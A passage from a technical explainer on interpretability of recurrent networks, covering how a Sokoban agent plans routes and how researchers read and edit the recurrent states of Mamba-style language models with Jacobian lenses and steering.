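| Stop it | Signals from targets and obstacles subtract activity. | A plot of the contributions to one gate |
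| Drop it | Negative values at a wall spread back along the route. | Making the negative values positive prevented this in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones |
| Choose a route | Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. | Weights, and their removal in one level |

A level with a single box shows how these steps fit together. The box can reach the target equally well by moving down and then right, or right and then down. By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible near the box and near the target, and "down" and "right" are about equally active at the box's square. Over the following ticks, the straight kernels lengthen the segments and the turning kernels join them at the corners. Four ticks later, "down" dominates at the box's square because the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right"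 channel does. The route that starts with "right" then fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The network doesn't always choose the shorter route. In another experiment, it started with two partial routes already in its state, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. Short routes normally have an advantage simply because they connect sooner.

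Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search, even within the same group. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or compares their values, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search. The 2025 results do show the network representing competing routes at the same time and following the more active one. The group now calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. That seems reasonable if optimisation is defined loosely, but a route's activity is a poor measure of its value because it ignores the route's length.

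### What the kernels leave out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial, and they could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. A weighted sum of current board features and future moves had an average correlation of 0.66 with the box channels, which corresponds to about 44% of the variance. They regard this as a lower bound because a simple fit misses gradual changes and rejected routes. The correlation with board features alone was below 0.2 for every channel, so the channels hold more than a copy of the board.

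Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps, and nobody knows what makes it switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change which plan it adopts, for no apparent reason. Bush and colleagues also ran the network on levels that did not contain the agent. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, but in some levels the finished plan later disappeared from the state.

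Four more DRCs, trained from different random starts, also had path channels and kernels that extend routes, and most had clear suppression between directions, so the mechanism does not depend on one training run. But all of them share the same grid-shaped state, and the method relies on it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the findings on the DRC as criteria, and two of its four criteria for probing specify convolutional LSTM layers and probes confined to a small area of the board. Neither criterion would make sense for a state that isn't laid out like the board.

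A network can form a plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues probed a ResNet, which processes each board from scratch, and decoded future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's 86.4%. The ResNet's plan did not improve from one move to the next, since the network carried nothing over. It is less clear how a recurrent network with a flat state would behave. The flat LSTM of Guez and colleagues played worse and gained nothing from extra time, so it may not have learned to plan in this way. If it had, its plan could be spread over units in no particular order, and a researcher would have to find the directions for each square before plotting a route.

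## Language models with very large recurrent states

The Sokoban agent's state has 9,600 units laid out like the board. Some large language models of 2026 also have recurrent states, with far more values and no such layout. Their recurrent layers come from two related families. In state-space layers, such as those of the Mamba series, old contents fade at a rate that depends on the text. Linear-attention layers, such as Gated DeltaNet, store pairs of keys and values in a matrix. Both kinds process text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and keep a state of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

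Large models often combine recurrent layers with transformer attention layers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two such hybrids from NVIDIA, with 120 billion and 30 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion. NVIDIA developed Lightning from an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano. According to NVIDIA's *Model Overview*, Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers, which are recurrent, 6 attention layers, and 23 mixture-of-experts layers, which process each token separately. Most of the layers that carry information between tokens are therefore recurrent. But the attention layers keep a record of every earlier token, so the recurrent state is only part of the model's memory.

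### A sum of past writes

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update of a state-space layer as

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $s_t$ is its state and $y_t$ is its output. $B_t$ sets what the token writes to the state, $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out. If the state starts at zero, repeated substitution gives

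$$s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j x_j$$

Each earlier token adds its own term to the state, as each input did in the linear delay networks. Those networks applied the same matrix at every step, so what happened to an input depended only on its age. In these language models, what happens to a token's term also depends on which tokens come afterwards. If a token writes 1 to a single value and each of the next 20 tokens keeps 99% of it, 0.82 is left. If one of those 20 tokens keeps only 10%, 0.08 is left.

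The sum is exact within a layer, but the state is still not a linear function of the text. The layer calculates $A_t$ and $B_t$ from its input, and above the first layer that input depends on earlier tokens. Changing one word can therefore change every later write and decay.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, set out the updates of several designs side by side. A layer has several heads, which are separate memories working in parallel. In Mamba-2, $A_t$ is a single number for each head, so everything in a head fades at the same rate. Gated DeltaNet can also replace one particular item. Its state in each head is a matrix $M$, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemJev*, update by

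$$M_i = \alpha_i M_{i-1} + \beta_i\, k_i \big(v_i - \alpha_i M_{i-1}^\top k_i\big)^\top$$

The token supplies a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ to store under that key. The number $\alpha_i$ sets how much of the old matrix the layer keeps, and $\beta_i$ sets the strength of the write. The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and the value the matrix currently returns for that key. To read the matrix, the layer multiplies $M^\top$ by a query vector.

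In a small example, keys have two coordinates, values are single numbers, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Storing 3 under the key (1,0) and 5 under (0,1) gives the state (3,5), and the query (1,0) returns 3. Storing 7 under (1,0) then changes the state to (7,5), whereas a rule that only added would give (10,5). When keys overlap, storing a new item can damage an old one, which is a form of the interference between overlapping directions in the delay networks. For example, storing 1 under (0.6,0.8) changes the state (3,5) to (0.12,1.16), so the query (1,0) returns 0.12 instead of 3.

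### Twelve million values

MemJev is a memory for robots, which have to remember things such as which of several shuffled cups hides a cube. It is built on a vision-language model with 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 heads, and each head has a matrix of 128 × 128 values:

$$24 \times 32 \times 128 \times 128 \approx 12.6 \text{ million}$$

At one second per value, looking at every trace would take 146 days. There is also little reason to expect single values to mean anything. Rotating all of a head's keys and queries in the same way changes the numbers in its matrix but not its output, much like the change of basis in the linear delay networks.

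Researchers can still test such a state as a whole. Park and colleagues limited the model's attention to the last eight camera frames, so anything older could affect a decision only through the recurrent state. The robot succeeded in 57.3% of simulated tasks. Success fell to 26.8% when they rebuilt the state from those eight frames before every decision, and to 36.6% when they used a state from another episode of the same task. When they stopped writing to the state while the robot acted, success on counting tasks fell from 67% to 13%, as expected if the state holds the running count. These interventions show that the robot depends on its state, but they can't show which values hold the count.

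A large state does not automatically hold the history a task needs. When its attention was restricted to the current frame, the original model correctly answered 35.7% of questions about earlier events with its recurrent state and 31.2% without it. After training on such questions, it correctly answered 91.1% with the state and 33.7% without it.

Asking a recurrent model about its memory also changes that memory, because the model updates its state as it processes the question. MemJev therefore processes each question on a copy of the state and then discards the copy.

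### From a state to a ranking of words

In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose asked whether interpretability tools made for transformers also work on recurrent language models. They tested tuned lenses, which translate a model's intermediate activations into predicted words, and steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change the output. According to Wang and Reid, this work showed that some tools do work on recurrent models and can benefit from their compressed state.

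Wang and Reid applied a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, to the recurrent state itself. Gurnee and colleagues had introduced the lens for transformers, where it is used to read the residual stream. This is the vector that represents the current token, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each word in its vocabulary.

The lens is a matrix for each layer $\ell$:

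$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad Z = \sum_u z_u$$

Here $z_u$ is the residual stream at the top of the model at token $u$. The derivative measures how a small change in the state would change this vector at the current and later tokens. The lens is the average of this derivative over 1,000 passages of text. To read a state, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into word scores the way the model itself does. If "Seattle" scores highest, the state tends, on average, to push the model towards "Seattle". Unlike a probe, the lens needs no examples labelled with the concept.

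The average can hide effects that depend on context. If a value raises a word's score in half of all passages and lowers it equally in the other half, the lens will not show the effect. Context matters a lot in the residual stream of Mamba-2. Wang and Reid compared the exact sensitivities in 200 passages and found an average pairwise cosine of only 0.03 in the first layer, rising to 0.54 near the top.

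### What the lens recovered

One of the test prompts is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", which the model should complete with "Canada". Seattle is a likely intermediate step, though the prompt doesn't mention it. Wang and Reid used six families of prompts with known intermediate concepts and looked up each concept's best rank across all layers. A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores about 0.5, and one ranked below 100th scores 0.

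The table gives the average scores for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters. The fourth column shows the best result from three lenses applied to the residual stream: the Jacobian lens, a tuned lens and the logit lens, which applies the final conversion directly. For the last column, Wang and Reid shuffled the values of the state in a fixed way before applying the lens.

| Prompts | State | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, best lens | Shuffled state |
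|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.040 |

The state gave the highest score in every family. The shuffled control is needed because taking the best rank from 63 layers gives a word many chances to rank highly by luck. Scores from the shuffled state were mostly close to zero, so the lens depends on the positions of the values in the state. The result was weak for poetry, where the state scored only 0.052 more than its shuffled version. A score of 0.101 corresponds to a concept ranked about 63rd.

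For order of operations, the state leads the Jacobian lens on the residual stream by 0.335, but it leads the tuned lens, which reads the residual stream better in this family, by only 0.129. For typo correction, the state leads all three lenses by about 0.4.

These scores measure how well the lens recovers a concept, not how often the model answers correctly. On a separate set of 90 two-step questions, this model answered only 25 correctly. The model may fail to use an intermediate step even when the lens can read it.

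The state and the residual stream also complement each other. Scaling their readings to the same length and adding them raised the score on multi-step questions to 0.679. In the other three Mamba models, the better of two state lenses beat the Jacobian lens on the residual stream in four or five of the six families. This comparison somewhat favours the state, because the better state lens was chosen separately for each family.

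### Plotting a word instead of a unit

Wang and Reid track the rank of one word, whereas an activation trace follows one unit through a text. Their plots show the prompt's tokens on one axis, the model's layers on the other, and the word's rank as colour. Readers can understand these plots without knowing which of the state's many values are involved.

For the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" appears in both lenses' output at the end of "Needle". In layer 28, the state lens then ranks it first at every token until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token. This looks like a memory held in the state until the model uses it. In a second plot, for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appears late in the residual stream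 and never enters the state's top 100, yet the model gives the correct month number, 5. Wang and Reid chose both examples, so the plots show that each pattern occurs but not how often.

A word's rank can also change when its score does not. If "Seattle" keeps a score of 5 while three other words rise from 4 to 6, it falls from first to fourth, although the state may hold it as strongly as before. Plotting the score next to the rank would show this. A steady first place also doesn't show that the state kept an old write, since later tokens could have written "Seattle" again. Because the state is a sum of past writes and the lens is linear up to the final conversion, one could check this by splitting the reading in layer 28 into a part from each earlier token and seeing whether the part from "Needle" lasts.

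To avoid relying on chosen prompts, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words, such as countries and first names. After each word, they counted how many of the words read so far ranked in the top five in at least one layer. The count can exceed five because the top five can differ between layers. On one list, the count for the state of a Mamba-3 model was 6 after 20 words, 6 after 40, 5 after 60 and 9 after 80. Averaged over the last quarter of the lists, the count was 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

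These counts are not memory capacities. When Wang and Reid extended the analysis of Mamba-1 from a few layers to all 63, its count rose from 0.3 to 7.5. An apparent improvement between Mamba generations disappeared when they examined the same number of layers in each. Counting differently gave about 18.6 words for Mamba-2 rather than 6.7. The models also never had to repeat the list. A useful baseline would be the number of countries and names that rank in the top five without having been on the list, since a state that held only "this is a list of countries" might favour common ones.

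The lens found 2.1 words in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. This is not a fair measure of Pythia's memory, because its attention layers can also read separate records of all 80 words, which the lens did not cover. The same is true of Lightning's attention layers.

### Newton instead of Isaac

To test whether the models use what the lens finds, Wang and Reid edited the state. Suppose a model is about to answer "Canada" when asked to name a country, and the edit should make it answer "Brazil". Let $a$ and $b$ be the lens directions for the two words, each of length 1. An existing method exchanges the state's coordinates along the two directions. This can backfire when the coordinate along $a$ is negative. With $a = (1,0)$, $b = (0,1)$ and a state of (−2,1), the exchange gives (1,−2), which lowers the coordinate for "Brazil" from 1 to −2. Wang and Reid therefore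 proposed

$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

which gives (−4,3) and so raises it to 3. They call this sign-guarded steering.

In edits to Mamba-2's state alone, the exchange put the new word among the five most likely next words in 1 of 335 trials, and guarded steering did so in 258. Random edits of the same size never succeeded, and neither did guarded edits with the direction reversed. A much smaller edit succeeded in only 49 trials but improved the word's rank in 332.

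This success is partly built into the method. The lens direction for "Brazil" is defined as the change to the state that most raises the score of "Brazil" on average. Moving the state in that direction should make the model more likely to output the word, even if it does not normally use that direction to represent the country.

Two-step questions are a harder test. If the model is about to output Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the answer should become "Isaac". When Wang and Reid edited the state and the residual stream together, all four recurrent models in this test output "Newton" instead. The table shows how many of 90 questions had this outcome with guarded steering.

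| Model | Both edited: right new answer | Both edited: edited concept | State edited: right new answer | State edited: edited concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 4 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 6 | 37 | 2 | 10 |
| Mamba-3 | 0 | 74 | 16 | 14 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1 | 73 | 5 | 31 |

In each Mamba model, one of the 90 questions already counted as a success before any edit. The 15 new successes in Mamba-3 are therefore the best evidence that a state edit can pass through a second step. In one Mamba-3 question, the edit replaced "elephant" with "snake", which made "tongue" the correct answer. Editing the state alone produced "tongue", but editing the residual stream as well produced "snake". The extra edit may have promoted "snake" so strongly that it displaced "tongue", but Wang and Reid could not establish the cause.

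The lens reads Mamba-2's state well, but this doesn't establish that the model uses what the lens reads. Editing the state gave only one new success in 90. In another test, Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from the state in each of the middle 33 layers, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may not need those directions for these questions, or the same information may remain in the residual stream or the rest of the state.

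They also inserted a word such as "lightning" into the state and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The Lightning model named the word in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. The prompt supplied the start of the reply, including the statement that the model had detected a thought, so the test shows that inserted content can reach the output, but not that a model detects the insertion by itself.

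### Recall from a fixed-size state

The capacity limit of a fixed-size state applies to these models too. Zhou (2026) proves in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that no model can combine a fixed-size state, a fixed amount of computation per token and accurate recall of facts whose number grows in proportion to the length of the text. Like the earlier estimate for *War and Peace*, the proof compares the number of bits in the state with the number the facts require. MemJev's state has about 403 million bits at 32 bits per value, so by this measure it could hold about 24 million random words from a vocabulary of 100,000.

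The way a layer reads its matrix sets a much lower limit. A head whose keys have 128 coordinates can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 keys. MemJev's 768 heads could therefore cover at most 98,304 keys, even if no two heads stored the same one. Overlapping keys interfere with each other, which lowers the number further. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this interference and loss from compression as main risks of such updates.

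Interference can also make recall fail when the state has plenty of room. Boesch and Wee trained very small models to store pairs of symbols and return the second symbol when given the first. A Gated DeltaNet with 1,024 state values was right 98% of the time with 32 pairs. But when unrelated symbols came between the pairs and the question, models of this kind fell to chance with only four pairs. They did equally badly at every gap length tested, and changing the update rule did not help. A lack of capacity cannot explain this, since four pairs take less room than 32. Fading is also an unlikely cause, because it should do more damage over longer gaps.

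Part of the short-term memory in these models lies outside the matrix. The 98% score required a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. Without the convolution, accuracy fell to 52% under the same training settings. A lens or plot that covers only the matrix misses the small buffer of recent inputs that the convolution needs. In MemJev, this buffer adds 1.5 MiB to a state of 48 MiB.

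Boesch and Wee traced the failure with four pairs to training. When they started with short gaps and lengthened them gradually, the same design went from 2% to 100% in the best case, although only 7 of 10 training runs succeeded. A failed recall test therefore doesn't show that a state is too small, because the network may not have learned to protect what it stored. On sequences of 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the gap was lengthened on a fixed schedule, but all six succeeded when it was lengthened only while accuracy held up.
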